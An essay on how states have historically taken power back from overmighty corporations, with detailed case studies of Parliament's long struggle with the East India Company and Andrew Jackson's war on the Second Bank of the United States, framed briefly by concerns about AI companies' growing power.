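# How states historically reclaimed power from overmighty corporations

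## What it means for a state to take power back from a company

An overmighty corporation is a company whose power over territory, an essential service or politics rivals the government's. The adjective goes back to the 1470s, when the English jurist John Fortescue warned of "overmighty subjects", nobles with enough land and followers to defy the king. From the seventeenth century on, some companies reached a similar position. A few governed provinces and kept armies, and later ones controlled a country's credit, fuel or telephone lines. A reassertion is an action by which a state takes back a power that a company holds. States have attempted this, with very mixed results, since at least 1767, when the British Parliament opened its first inquiry into the East India Company.

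Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that AI is already moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and AI research. A company that had it might out-plan the officials trying to restrain it, and no state has yet had to take power back from such a company.

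### Powers that states grant

A charter is the legal grant that creates a company and sets its powers, often for a fixed number of years. It makes the company a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and which does not die with its founders. Limited liability protects the shareholders from the company's debts. Ciepley explains in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that entity shielding does the reverse, protecting the company from its shareholders' debts. A shareholder's creditors may take the shares, but neither they nor the shareholder can pull cash or machinery out of the firm. A partner who leaves a classic partnership takes a portion of the assets, but a shareholder who wants to leave a corporation has to sell the shares, so the capital remains in the firm and can accumulate for generations.

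Watson (2026) argues in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations* that only companies and states have perpetual life, a locked-in fund and the right to make internal rules, and that these attributes let a company grow until it rivals the state that created it. In *Beyond Public and Private*, Ciepley (2013) calls corporations "franchise governments" because a board's authority comes from the state through the charter. It cannot come from the shareholders, since the board begins running the firm before issuing any stock. On this view, a state that regulates a company is redefining a privilege it granted, not intruding on private property.

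An article at Econlib, an economics reference site, disputes that incorporation is a privilege for the state to redefine. It argues that incorporating today only requires filing a form, which officials accept automatically, and that business partners could adopt every corporate feature by contract without wronging anyone. The argument is reasonable for lenders and suppliers, who can read the terms and refuse, but much weaker for strangers. A pedestrian hit by a company's truck has agreed to nothing, and the article sets liability for such injuries aside as a separate issue. Watson would let such victims bring claims against the shareholders.

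History also counts against the idea that large companies could rest on contracts alone, without the state. China enacted a modern corporation statute in 1904, yet almost no businesses used the corporate form until decades later. Zhang and Morley, in *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation*, attribute this to the weakness of the Chinese state: large groups of strangers would not pool their money without courts able to enforce the same rules on all of them. Zhang and Morley concede that their six historical cases cannot prove the thesis. If they are right, every large company depends on the state daily, which gives the state leverage. But if a government uses that leverage by bending the rules against one company, it gives the shareholders of every other company a reason to worry.

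States have granted companies much more than legal form. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the East India Company a monopoly of English trade in the Indian Ocean region. Rulers also gave some chartered companies the power to wage war and to conduct diplomacy with non-Christian polities, as Blumlo notes in *Review of Outsourcing Empire*. *Outsourcing Empire*, by the political scientists Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman, uses the term "company-states" for chartered companies that also govern, tax and make war.

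Contracts also grant power to companies, though less visibly. Under a concession, a government lets a company pump oil or run a railway in return for payments. Under a supply contract, a ministry may come to depend on one firm's weapons or software. Both bind the state, so a later government that wants different terms may have to pay damages for breaking the old ones.

American legislatures could once bargain with companies regularly because each corporation needed their approval, but they gave up that opportunity. Teachout (2026), in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, counts only about 319 corporations in the United States in 1800, each created by a special act that legislators could debate and refuse. American judges let a corporation do only what its charter expressly allowed, whereas English common law let it do anything not expressly forbidden (Keller, 1997). But special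 acts were often corrupt favors to the well-connected, and democratic reformers joined investors in pushing for general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met the requirements incorporate by filling out a form and paying a fee. New York passed one in 1811, and nearly every state had followed by the 1860s. These laws let far more people form corporations, but they also meant that a growing company no longer needed a legislature's vote.

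### Powers that no state granted

Companies usually gain control of an essential service through growth and acquisition. When a company owns the pipeline, telephone exchange or online marketplace that everyone else must use, it sets terms for its competitors and customers. Watson describes the large technology platforms as trading in a market while also owning its infrastructure and writing its rules. Watson cites the legal scholar Lina Khan, who argues in her work on Amazon that a dominant platform can exclude rivals even while its customers pay less.

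Two legal forms, the trust and the holding company, made such control easier to assemble in the United States. In a trust, stockholders in several companies transfer their shares to a single set of trustees and receive certificates for a share of the combined earnings, according to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*. The trustees then choose the directors of every company in the group. This arrangement avoided a rule, in force in most states at the time, that prohibited one corporation from owning stock in another. A holding company is a corporation that owns enough stock in other corporations to control them. It became practical on a large scale once New Jersey loosened its incorporation law. Standard Oil used first a trust and then a holding company (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*). By then Americans were calling almost any very big business a "trust", which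 is why US competition law is still called antitrust law.

A company can use money in politics to protect a position it has already won. Lamoreaux gives the example of Standard Oil, which contributed $250,000 to the fund against William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. Campaign gifts, lobbying and jobs for former officials are mostly lawful, so they are hard to count as a seizure of power even where they have a large effect on legislation.

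Armed force seems the clearest case of a power that a company should not have, yet its origins are mixed. The Dutch East India Company had 150 ships and 15,000 men by 1650. Its founders had meant it to fight, but they could not decide from Amsterdam whom it fought. One of its officials in Asia remarked that "we do things here as we best understand and decide them", a line Colley quotes in a London Review of Books review of Phillips and Sharman's book. The English company went further and claimed sovereignty for itself through war, according to research described in Inkstick's *The Company and the State*. A company can use a granted monopoly to pay for an army and then conquer what nobody granted it, and cancelling its charter at that point does not remove its garrisons.

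### The instruments

States have used seven main instruments against companies, often more than one in the same dispute.

| Instrument | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of a charter | Lets the legal grant run out and declines to renew it | The Second Bank of the United States lost its federal charter in 1836. |
| Regulation | Leaves the owners in place and sets rules for prices, service or conduct | The Hepburn Act of 1906 let a US commission set maximum railroad rates. |
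| Divestiture | Forces the company to separate into independently owned parts | The US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. |
| Nationalization | Transfers the company or its assets to state ownership, with or without compensation | Mexico took over the holdings of foreign oil companies in 1938. |
| Temporary seizure | Takes control for a limited time, then hands the company back | The US government ran the country's railroads from 1917 to 1920. |
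| Prosecution of owners | Brings criminal charges against the people who control the company | Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, in 2003. |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Stops buying from the company, and may forbid its own suppliers to do so | In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. |

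The instruments place very different demands on the state. Letting a charter lapse requires only that a legislature or a president block its renewal, but it works only on companies whose charters expire, and general incorporation made those rare. Nationalization requires the most, since the state must run what it has taken. Regulation leaves the skilled staff and the records inside the company, so the regulator depends on the company for much of its information. Excluding a company from government contracts reduces its revenue, but the government also loses a supplier, perhaps its best one.

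One statute can give the state several tools. The Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, let the government sue to dissolve a combination and also made monopolizing a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. However, a conviction removes a person but leaves the company's power intact until somebody decides who gets the shares.

Many disputes end in a settlement. In a consent decree, the government and the company draft an order together and ask a court to enter it, as Karst explains in *Consent Decree*. If the judge approves, the agreement becomes a court order, and a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt. The government gets a result without risking a loss at trial, but it usually accepts less than it first demanded and needs someone to monitor the company's compliance for years.

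Compensation is the payment a state makes to owners for what it takes. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and investors' home governments have long demanded something similar from foreign states. The amount is hard to settle because governments tend to favor book value, roughly what the company spent on its plant minus wear, while owners want the value of the profits they expected, which for an oil field can be many times higher. Generous payment can persuade owners not to resist. The Hudson's Bay Company, whose chartered claims nominally covered a twelfth of the world's land surface, surrendered them around 1870 for £300,000 and some land, and went on trading. Regulation and divestiture normally involve no such payment, because the owners keep their shares.

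### Five questions for every case

The instruments alone do not explain why one government succeeds where another, using the same law, fails. Five questions help with the comparison:

1. Did the state keep legal authority over the company?
2. Did it have superior force?
3. Did it have replacement capacity, meaning the people, knowledge and equipment to run, or do without, what it took?
4. Which interests backed it?
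5. What event triggered action?

Governments can sign away their legal authority over corporations. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that a charter is a contract, which a state may not impair. Legislatures responded by reserving the right to amend or revoke new charters. Authority can also belong to the wrong government. A state could punish a corporation it had chartered, but the corporation could then move to a friendlier state. Lamoreaux writes that federal judges at first hesitated to use the Sherman Act against state-chartered corporations because they feared undermining the states' own powers over them.

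Force matters even when nobody uses it, because a court order has little effect on a company that can ignore the bailiffs. If the company is foreign, any comparison of its force with the state's has to include its home government's navy. Phillips and Sharman consider the matter settled for modern firms, which have no private aircraft carriers or armored divisions. Colley is less sure, and suggests that a company with advanced enough technology could do without these by controlling or subverting the weapons that states own. Colley's example, Huawei, is conjecture, but a count of soldiers does leave out whoever controls the systems the soldiers rely on.

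A state's ability to replace a company is easy to overestimate. Troops can occupy a refinery in a morning, but the engineers may leave, the tankers may belong to someone else, and the buyers may side with the old owners. The more a company's power depends on what its staff know, the less a state gains by seizing its property. A government can sometimes replace a company without taking over its operations, by buying from a rival or importing.

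As for backers, Chesterman describes a mismatch in AI governance that also fits many older cases. Users would benefit from restraining the companies but have little leverage to do it, and the companies, which could restrain themselves, have no interest in doing so. Someone therefore has to organize the people who are losing out. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Chesterman credits journalists and organized labor with much of that work in the United States after the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of great industrial fortunes. Business rivals are often just as important, though they may want the company's power for themselves.

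The question about triggers exists because states tend to act late. Chesterman cites a dilemma that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980: control is easy early on, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, and by the time the harms are plain, control has become difficult. A war, a bankruptcy, a rebellion or the fear of a future threat can prompt a state to act. British and Canadian politicians moved against the Hudson's Bay Company's territorial rule when they began to worry, after the American Civil War, that the United States would expand into the company's nearly empty lands. In hindsight, a historian can nearly always find some trigger for an event that did happen, so a better test is whether similar shocks had occurred before without any action.

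### Where the power ends up

A company can lose power without the public gaining any, so each case has to be judged by who held the power afterwards. Power returns to the public when it goes to officials whom citizens can remove or courts can check, such as those at a regulator or public agency, or when it is spread across a market that no single firm controls. It passes to a ruler when one person or a small circle controls the company's assets without such checks. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, for instance, the main oil-producing unit of Yukos went to a state company whose chairman was a close aide to President Vladimir Putin. Sometimes the power goes back to the company or its successors. The Allied occupation of Japan broke up the zaibatsu, a set of family-controlled business groups, after 1945, but firms from these groups later regrouped in looser form.

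These verdicts depend on when one judges and which public one has in mind. When the Dutch East India Company collapsed in the 1790s, the Dutch government took over its territories as colonies. The Dutch state had recovered power from a company, but the people of Java had exchanged one foreign ruler for another.

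## Parliament and the East India Company, 1767–1874

In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the East India Company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. He had little choice, because the Company had been the real power in the province since 1757, when its commander, Robert Clive, defeated Bengal's ruler, the nawab, at the battle of Plassey. The grant covered about 10 million people, twice the population of England. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 50,000 soldiers and took in between five and six million pounds a year. The historian William Dalrymple wrote in an August 2026 New York Times essay, reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next, that by 1803 the Company's army had some 200,000 men, roughly twice as many as the British Army. For much of the eighteenth century the London headquarters had as few as 35 staff.

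Nobody had settled who owned Bengal. The Crown had chartered the Company, but the Mughal emperor had granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and its own soldiers had won most of the battles. Parliament could change the terms of the Company's rule if its authority to govern came from the Crown, but doing so looked like confiscation if the Company governed in its own right.

### A privilege becomes a right

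Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces how the directors understood their power to rule, using the records of all 16,740 meetings that the Company's managers and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. Because "sovereignty" was not yet a settled term, Srivastava looked for the language of rights, and counted how often the Company's authority to rule appeared on the agenda of directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775. The count rises around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch, rises again after the diwani, and peaks in 1773. Srivastava concludes that the directors stopped treating their power as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as the Company's own right. Srivastava attributes this change to war, because each peace negotiation forced the Company to state what it ruled and by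 what right.

In 1698, when the East India Company's directors were fighting off a rival company, they petitioned in defence of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In their petitions during the dispute of 1772–73, they wrote only of their rights.

This account makes the shift look cleaner than it was, though. In the 1680s the directors already thought that the Crown's sovereignty ended at the borders of England and Wales, and in 1689 they told their officials in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". The directors also never stopped citing the charter. The new language peaked in 1773, when Parliament made its first serious attempt to regulate the Company, so some of it may have been a reaction to that attempt rather than a cause of it. Still, Parliament did face directors who said in writing that it had no right to do what it was about to do.

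### Payment before control, 1767–1773

In 1767 the East India Company's directors separated the tax revenue of Bengal from their trading profits and declared that the government had no claim to it. Parliament opened an inquiry. The prime minister, Lord Chatham, held that the territory legally belonged to the Crown, while Edmund Burke, later the Company's fiercest critic, defended its chartered privileges. The Company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, and in return the state left the question of ownership unsettled. The payments gave the Treasury a stake in the conquests but left the Company's power intact.

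The Company soon stopped its payments to the government. War and corruption had drained its funds, and Dutch smugglers had taken its American tea trade. A famine made worse by the Company's negligence had killed perhaps a fifth of the people of Bengal. In June 1772 a London banker who had speculated in Company stock fled to escape his debts, setting off a banking panic. By the fall the directors were asking for a bailout.

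Srivastava puts the loan to the Company at £1.5 million and Dalrymple puts it at £1.4 million. Both seem to be right about different stages, since the directors petitioned for £1.5 million and Parliament lent £1.4 million in 1773.

In return for the money, Lord North, now prime minister, wanted a say in who governed in India. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general at Calcutta and named the first one, Warren Hastings, along with four councillors. It also made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India on revenue, war and government. The directors fought hardest over appointments, which they called "their undoubted legal right". They also had a practical reason to care who was appointed, since a letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for an official there to start a war and sign the peace. At one point the Company said it would rather refuse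 the money than accept the terms, but it eventually accepted them.

The House of Commons had meanwhile resolved that territory won by British subjects belonged to the Crown, but North chose not to press the claim. He also left the trade monopoly alone because it was the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain.

Many members of Parliament owned Company shares, which gave them a reason to treat it gently. Dalrymple writes that about 40 percent of them were shareholders, while lower estimates for the same period are nearer a quarter. The 40 percent figure deserves some caution because the same passage also says that one MP in 20 sat on the Company's board. That would be about 28 men, which cannot be right for any one time because the board had 24 seats. Even if only a quarter of the Commons held shares, more than a hundred members were voting on matters that affected the value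 of their own shares.

To help the Company recover financially, Parliament's rescue also let it ship unsold tea directly to America, undercutting the merchants there. In December 1773, Bostonians threw the tea into the harbor. The quarrel over taxing the colonies was already years old, so Dalrymple overstates the law's role when he says it cost Britain thirteen colonies.

### Fox fails and Pitt succeeds, 1783–1784

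The weakness of the 1773 settlement became clear in 1782, when Parliament called on the directors to remove Hastings for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August but reversed their decision in October, arguing against weakening the governor-general's authority during a war with the Marathas, a confederacy in western and central India.

Parliament's next attempt was much bolder. In November 1783 Charles James Fox, a minister in a coalition with North, introduced a bill to replace the directors with seven commissioners named by Parliament. The directors protested that the bill would seize their property and continue a trade "at their risk but without their consent or control". Fox's opponents made the more damaging objection that whoever picked the commissioners would control thousands of well-paid jobs in India, and that Fox was picking his friends. The Commons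 passed the bill, but George III let the Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy, and they rejected it by 95 votes to 76. The king dismissed the government the next day.

William Pitt the Younger, the new prime minister, avoided the dispute over appointments that had sunk Fox. Pitt's India Act of 1784 set up six Commissioners for the Affairs of India, soon known as the Board of Control, who could read and change the directors' instructions on war, revenue and government. This gave the state the final say on policy. The directors kept the trade and most of the appointments, and it was the appointments that they and their friends in Parliament cared about most. They also kept the power to recall a governor-general, which they used as late as 1844.

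The Act also forbade "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion in India". Successive governors-general nevertheless kept adding territory, above all Marquess Wellesley between 1798 and 1805, and by 1856 the Company or its allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*.

### The impeachment of Warren Hastings, 1788–1795

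Hastings came home in 1785 to the unanimous thanks of the directors. Burke, by now convinced that the Company's abuses in India would corrupt Britain too, persuaded the Commons to impeach him, which meant a trial before the House of Lords. The trial, with tickets selling for as much as £50, opened in February 1788 and lasted seven years.

The argument depended on where Hastings had got his power. Hastings had written that the Company held its rights over Benares by the law and custom of the Mughal empire, "and not by the provisions of any British Act of Parliament". If that were true, no court in London could have judged him. Burke answered that the Company was a subordinate sovereign, supreme over what it governed but always answerable to the power that had created it, and that no country had ever delegated absolute authority to anyone.

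The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. The Company lost nothing by the verdict and had not acted as if it expected to. Srivastava found no mention of the impeachment vote in the directors' minutes, no petition on Hastings's behalf, and no lawyer on retainer until almost two years after the inquiry began. The same directors had repeatedly petitioned Parliament whenever a bill threatened their appointments. They seem to have judged, correctly, that the trial of one retired employee did not threaten the institution.

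The Board of Control had been at work for more than three years when Warren Hastings's trial began, although Dalrymple's essay opens with the trial as the moment when the British state "finally flexed its muscles". The trial publicized the violence and corruption of Company rule and prompted seven years of public argument over the principle that Company officials answered to Parliament. This made later controls easier to pass.

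### Charters with an end date, 1793–1853

Between the trial and the rebellion, Parliament reduced the Company's power mainly when renewing its charter. The charter ran for twenty years at a time, an arrangement that the United States also used for its national banks. Henry Prinsep, a former member of the Council of India, wrote in *The India Question in 1853* that every twenty years since 1773, Parliament and the country had received a full account of how the Company had governed. Each renewal also gave the Company's opponents a chance to hold out for concessions.

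| Charter act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | A small part of its monopoly, as private merchants gained a quota of cargo space | Its trade and the government of India, under the Board of Control |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India, the power to keep missionaries out, and any claim to sovereignty of its own | The China trade, the tea trade and the government of India |
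| 1833 | The China tea monopoly and all its remaining trade | The administration of India in trust for the Crown, and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1853 | A third of the seats on its board, which went to Crown nominees, and the right to hand out civil service posts, which went to open competition | The administration of India, with no fixed term |

The 1813 act asserted the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over all the Company's territories, settling the question Chatham had raised in 1767. By then the Company could hardly object, because it needed Parliament to renew its charter. The 1833 act ended the Company's trade. The 1853 act no longer set a fixed term for the Company's government, and continued it only "until Parliament should otherwise provide".

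### Why the rebellion ended the arrangement

Parliament made other arrangements for governing India within five years. In 1857 the sepoys, the Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army, rose in revolt. The immediate cause was a rumor that new rifle cartridges, which soldiers had to bite open, carried grease from animals that were sacred to Hindus or forbidden to Muslims. The deeper causes were anger at high-handed rule and at the annexation of the kingdom of Oudh the year before. Dalrymple estimates that the war and its suppression killed hundreds of thousands of people.

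The revolt destroyed the Company's military power, the only asset that had made it hard to replace. Its largest army had disbanded or changed sides, and the Queen's regiments were reconquering northern India. By November 1858, close to 100,000 royal troops were in India, at sea or under orders to sail.

On February 12, 1858, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, introduced a bill to transfer the government of India from the Company to the Crown. In a speech recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, he said that he acted "not on the ground of any delinquency" but because he objected to the "double government". A despatch to India had to travel back and forth across London between the Board of Control and the directors, each altering the other's draft, and might leave a month late. MPs blamed ministers for decisions that the directors had made, such as hiring troopships. The directors also answered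 to shareholders, many of whom knew nothing of India. Palmerston also argued that Indian princes would respect a queen far more than "a mere Company of merchants", so the transfer would be worth a large reinforcement of troops.

Thomas Baring, who spoke for the Company's side, asked for one example of the directors obstructing the government during the crisis. Palmerston had offered only the troopships, a matter a committee was still examining. Baring also asked whether anyone in authority in India had requested the change. He objected mainly to the timing. If a new government arrived with a huge army in the middle of a war, he argued, Indians would take it as the start of an attack on their religions.

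Three days earlier Baring had presented the Company's petition. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, the Company's examiner of Indian correspondence, had written it. Mill pointed out that the Company had won an empire at its own expense while governments under Parliament's control were losing America, as The Victorian Web notes. His best argument, which Hansard also summarizes, was about responsibility. Ministers had held the deciding voice in Indian affairs since 1784. If India had been badly governed, he argued, it made no sense to abolish the Company, which could not have been chiefly at fault, and give all its power to ministers, who had shared in every error. A minister with a council he could ignore would be worse still, because the council would serve as a "screen" for his mistakes.

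None of this saved the Company, although the final law reflected the petition's warnings about the council. A week after his speech, Palmerston lost office over an unrelated bill. His successors, who had resisted the transfer in opposition, then carried it through. In July a member of Palmerston's side withdrew its own bill and, according to Hansard, described this as party differences yielding to the wishes of the nation.

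### The Act of 1858

*An Act for the better Government of India* (UK Parliament, August 2, 1858) transferred the Company's territories, powers and property to the Queen. A Secretary of State took over from both the directors and the Board of Control. He worked with a Council of India of fifteen members, most of whom had to have served or lived in India for at least ten years.

Palmerston had proposed a council of eight, all Crown nominees on eight-year terms. The final Act let the outgoing directors choose seven of the council's fifteen members from present and past directors, and gave every member tenure during good behavior. The Secretary of State could overrule a majority of the council on most matters if he recorded his reasons, but he needed a majority's approval to spend Indian revenue.

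Parliament avoided having to build a new administration by keeping nearly everything in place. The Company's officials in India kept their posts under the Crown, and its London clerks became the staff of the new department. Its treaties bound the Queen, and its orders stayed in force. Palmerston had told the Commons that the only difference in India would be the signature on the next despatch. This was nearly true of the civil administration, and this continuity is the main reason the handover went smoothly.

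Two clauses limited the new rulers in ways the Company had never been limited. Ministers who ordered a war in India had to tell Parliament within three months, or within a month of its next meeting if it was not sitting. They also needed the consent of both Houses to charge India for campaigns beyond its frontiers, except to repel an invasion or in a similar emergency.

### What the shareholders received

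The charter act of 1833 guaranteed East India Company shareholders £630,000 a year, a 10.5 percent dividend on £6 million of stock, in exchange for the Company's commercial assets, which the Company later valued in its petition at more than £15 million. The act also allowed Parliament to buy the shareholders out from April 1874 at £200 for every £100 of stock.

Over the forty years to 1874, the dividends come to about £25 million, and a buyout of all the stock at the agreed price adds £12 million. The 10.5 percent dividend was only about 4 percent a year on the assets that the shareholders gave up, somewhat more than British government bonds paid.

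Indian taxes funded the shareholders' annuity. Some shareholders had objected to this in 1833, but their amendment protesting against making the annuity a burden on the people of India failed. The 1858 Act kept the arrangement. It charged the dividend and all the Company's debts to "the Revenues of India alone", and it freed the Company from almost every claim arising from its past. The Company was reduced to an office, eventually with six directors, that passed the dividend on to the shareholders and whose running costs India also paid.

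The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* ended the dividend on April 30, 1874, let the Secretary of State offer shareholders other securities in its place, and provided for the Company's dissolution. No British government had ever had to use British taxes to buy the Company.

### The soldiers who objected

Only the Company's European soldiers resisted the transfer effectively. In February 1858 Palmerston had said that any of them who disliked the change would "in common justice" be entitled to leave. The Act that passed gave them no such right and declared the Company's forces to be the Queen's, on the same pay and terms.

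In the spring of 1859, European soldiers at Meerut and several other stations protested that they had enlisted with the Company and that the government could not transfer them to the Crown without their consent. They wanted either a discharge or a fresh enlistment with the usual cash bounty. The government first rejected their claim. Then, with the rebellion barely over and its own European troops refusing duty, it offered them a discharge and free passage home. About 10,000 men accepted. The state could manage without them because so many royal regiments were already in India, and within two years it had merged the remaining European units into the British Army.

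### Did the state master the Company?

Dalrymple concludes that "States can master corporations", and offers the history as a lesson for dealing with today's technology companies. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* draws a similar lesson. By Dalrymple's count, mastering the Company took 85 years, three parliamentary interventions, a famine, a bankruptcy and a colonial uprising.

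Parliament dismantled a company that had more soldiers than the king, but those soldiers were never much of a threat to Parliament. They were in India, half a year's sail away, while the directors, the shareholders and the charter were all in London. The Company needed the Royal Navy, London's credit and a charter renewal every twenty years, and it fought Parliament with petitions and the votes of its allies. Parliament's success may therefore not carry over to a company whose owners and assets are beyond the state's reach.

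Judging by the statutes, the state had final authority over Indian policy from 1784 and over nearly everything from 1833, so 1858 is also a doubtful date for its victory. By then the Board of Control had supervised the Company for 74 years, and the Company had not traded for a quarter of a century. Dalrymple told Time in an earlier interview that by the end it was "a sort of public-private partnership", which is more accurate than the image of an oligarch brought down in 1858. Palmerston insisted that the directors could still delay and obstruct, but he was arguing for his own bill, just as Mill had every reason to exaggerate the ministers' share of the blame.

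Early control makes the state look more responsible for what the Company did, though. Dalrymple attributes the conquest of India between 1756 and 1803 to a private company, not a nation-state. But from 1784 ministers could overrule the directors, under an act that forbade conquest, and the conquests continued. Slow mail explains some of this, but no minister gave the territory back, and the policies that led to the 1857 rebellion had passed through a government office.

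Indians gained no share in the power that passed from the Company to the Crown. Dalrymple concedes that the exploitation of India "continued much as before". The 1858 Act gave Indians no vote and no reserved seat on the council that controlled their taxes, and no Indian sat on it until 1907. Those taxes now also paid the salary of the Secretary of State in London.

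## Andrew Jackson and the Second Bank of the United States, 1829–1841

In April 1816 Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter, like the East India Company's. The Bank was a private company, but the federal government owned a fifth of its $35 million in capital and the president appointed five of its 25 directors. It held the government's money, made the government's payments and helped the government borrow. It also lent to merchants and farmers for profit. Economic Historian's *The Second Bank of the United States* puts the Bank's share of the country's bank lending at about 20 percent. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, set out to destroy the Bank.

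### How the Bank restrained other banks

Most of the money in circulation was notes issued by hundreds of state-chartered banks. Each note was a promise to pay specie (gold or silver coin) on demand. A bank made loans in its own notes, so it could profit by issuing far more than its specie would cover, as long as few people asked for coin at once.

The Bank's power over these state banks depended on the federal deposits, as Hammond (1947) explains in *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States*. Importers paid customs duties largely in state banknotes, which the collectors deposited with the Bank, making it a creditor of the banks that had issued them. The Bank could present the notes and demand specie, and a state bank that had lent too much then had to cut its lending or fail. To loosen credit, the Bank kept the notes in its vault, according to Hill's *The Second Bank of the United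 States*.

The Bank at first used this power badly. It lent recklessly until 1819 and then called in so much specie that many state banks went bankrupt. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Second Bank of the United States* names the Bank's mismanagement as the main domestic cause of the depression that followed, though the slump was worldwide. Nicholas Biddle, who became the Bank's president in 1823, ran it far better, and by 1829 the currency was in excellent condition. But the number of state banks had grown from 31 in 1801 to 329, and many of them resented the Bank's restraint on them.

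Biddle made the resentment worse. When a Senate committee asked whether the Bank ever oppressed the state banks, he answered "never", but added that it could have destroyed nearly all of them. Hammond reads this as a clumsy description of an ordinary regulatory power. That is fair to Biddle, but neither voters nor Congress could remove him from control of that power.

### The early recharter bill and the veto

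Jackson had lost money on worthless paper notes as a young man and distrusted all banks. In December 1829 he told Congress that the Bank had failed to establish "a uniform and sound currency". By the usual standard this was plainly untrue, but as Hammond points out, Jackson probably thought that only gold and silver were sound.

Biddle responded with one of the first nationwide corporate lobbying campaigns. Between early 1830 and July 1832, the Bank spent $50,000 to $100,000 on printing, lent about $100,000 to newspaper editors and lent perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 to members of Congress, according to Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War*. Biddle also sent agents to the Pennsylvania and New York legislatures, some of them carrying money for bribes. The Bank's defenders said that a congressman with good security had as much right to a loan as anyone else. But the campaign gave Jackson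 much better evidence for his earlier accusation that the Bank interfered in politics.

The charter still had four years to run. Louis McLane, the Treasury secretary and a friend of the Bank, indicated to Biddle that Jackson would accept a modified charter if the Bank waited until after the 1832 election. Trapani's *The Bank War* describes Biddle's fear that advisers hostile to the Bank would wreck any such deal. Henry Clay, who was running against Jackson, also wanted the Bank to apply at once, so that Jackson would have to sign the bill or defend a veto to the voters. Biddle applied in January 1832. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 20 in June, and the House passed it 107 to 85 on July 3.

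Jackson vetoed the bill to recharter the Bank on July 10, 1832. In his *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States*, he called the Bank a monopoly whose privileges had pushed its shares far above their face value, a gift of many millions to the stockholders. He also objected that its business escaped state taxes and that foreigners held some of its stock. The Supreme Court had upheld the Bank in 1819, but Jackson answered that Congress, the president and the Court must each judge the Constitution for themselves. Earlier presidents had mostly vetoed bills they thought unconstitutional, whereas Jackson also argued that this one was bad policy.

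One of Jackson's constitutional arguments applies to exclusive charters in general. In 1816 Congress had promised to charter no rival national bank for twenty years, and the new bill extended the promise by fifteen. Jackson held that one Congress may not "limit the discretion of their successors". Applied strictly, this rule would forbid many ordinary long-term contracts. Still, he was right that the promise prevented later Congresses from creating a competitor, however badly the Bank behaved.

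In the most famous passage of his veto message, Jackson complained that the rich and powerful "bend the acts of government to their selfish purposes". He also wrote that he would cheerfully have designed a bank without these faults if asked, but he never sent Congress a bill for one.

According to the encyclopedia entry *National bank veto*, the Senate voted 22 to 19 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds needed. In the fall Jackson beat Clay by 219 electoral votes to 49 and took the result as a mandate to destroy the Bank. But his popular margin had shrunk since 1828, so the Bank issue may have lost him votes.

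### Removing the deposits

The Bank would still hold the government's money until 1836. Trapani calls Jackson vindictive for refusing to wait. Jackson had a practical reason too, since the Bank had already lent to congressmen and could spend three more years seeking the two-thirds majority needed to override his veto.

Under the charter, only the Treasury secretary could order the deposits removed. McLane refused because he thought the Bank was the safest place for them. In June 1833 Jackson moved him to the State Department and replaced him with William Duane, a known opponent of the Bank. Duane also refused, calling the removal "arbitrary and needless". Jackson dismissed him in September and gave the post to the attorney general, Roger Taney, who issued the order within three days.

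The Treasury withdrew its deposits gradually. Customs collectors began taking new revenue to selected state banks, soon known as "pet banks", while the government paid its bills from its old balance of about $9 million or $10 million at the Bank. Most of that balance was gone by the end of 1833.

Jackson's opponents controlled the Senate, and in March 1834 they censured him by 26 votes to 20, the only time the Senate has censured a president. They argued that Congress had entrusted the federal deposits to the Treasury secretary, and that Jackson had taken control of public money by replacing secretaries until one obeyed. The charge was serious because some of the power the Bank was losing was going to the president himself. Jackson replied that he was the direct representative of the American people. His allies had the censure struck from the Senate's record in 1837.

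### Biddle's contraction

Biddle answered the removal by calling in loans. Trapani writes that the Bank reduced its business by more than $18 million in five months. Esbitt (1970), in *International Capital Flows and Domestic Economic Fluctuation*, uses the Bank's monthly accounts and finds that loans and discounts fell by $13.2 million, or about 21 percent, between August 1833 and July 1834. Esbitt's figure is safer to use because the dates and the items it covers are clear.

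Any bank losing $10 million in deposits had to shrink, and a careful banker would also have built up reserves, as Biddle did by $2.8 million. Prudence could therefore explain much of the contraction, but Biddle also hoped that hardship would turn the public against Jackson and force him to return the deposits. The interest rate on short-term commercial loans in New York and Boston rose from 7 percent or less in early 1833 to 24 percent by the end of January 1834.

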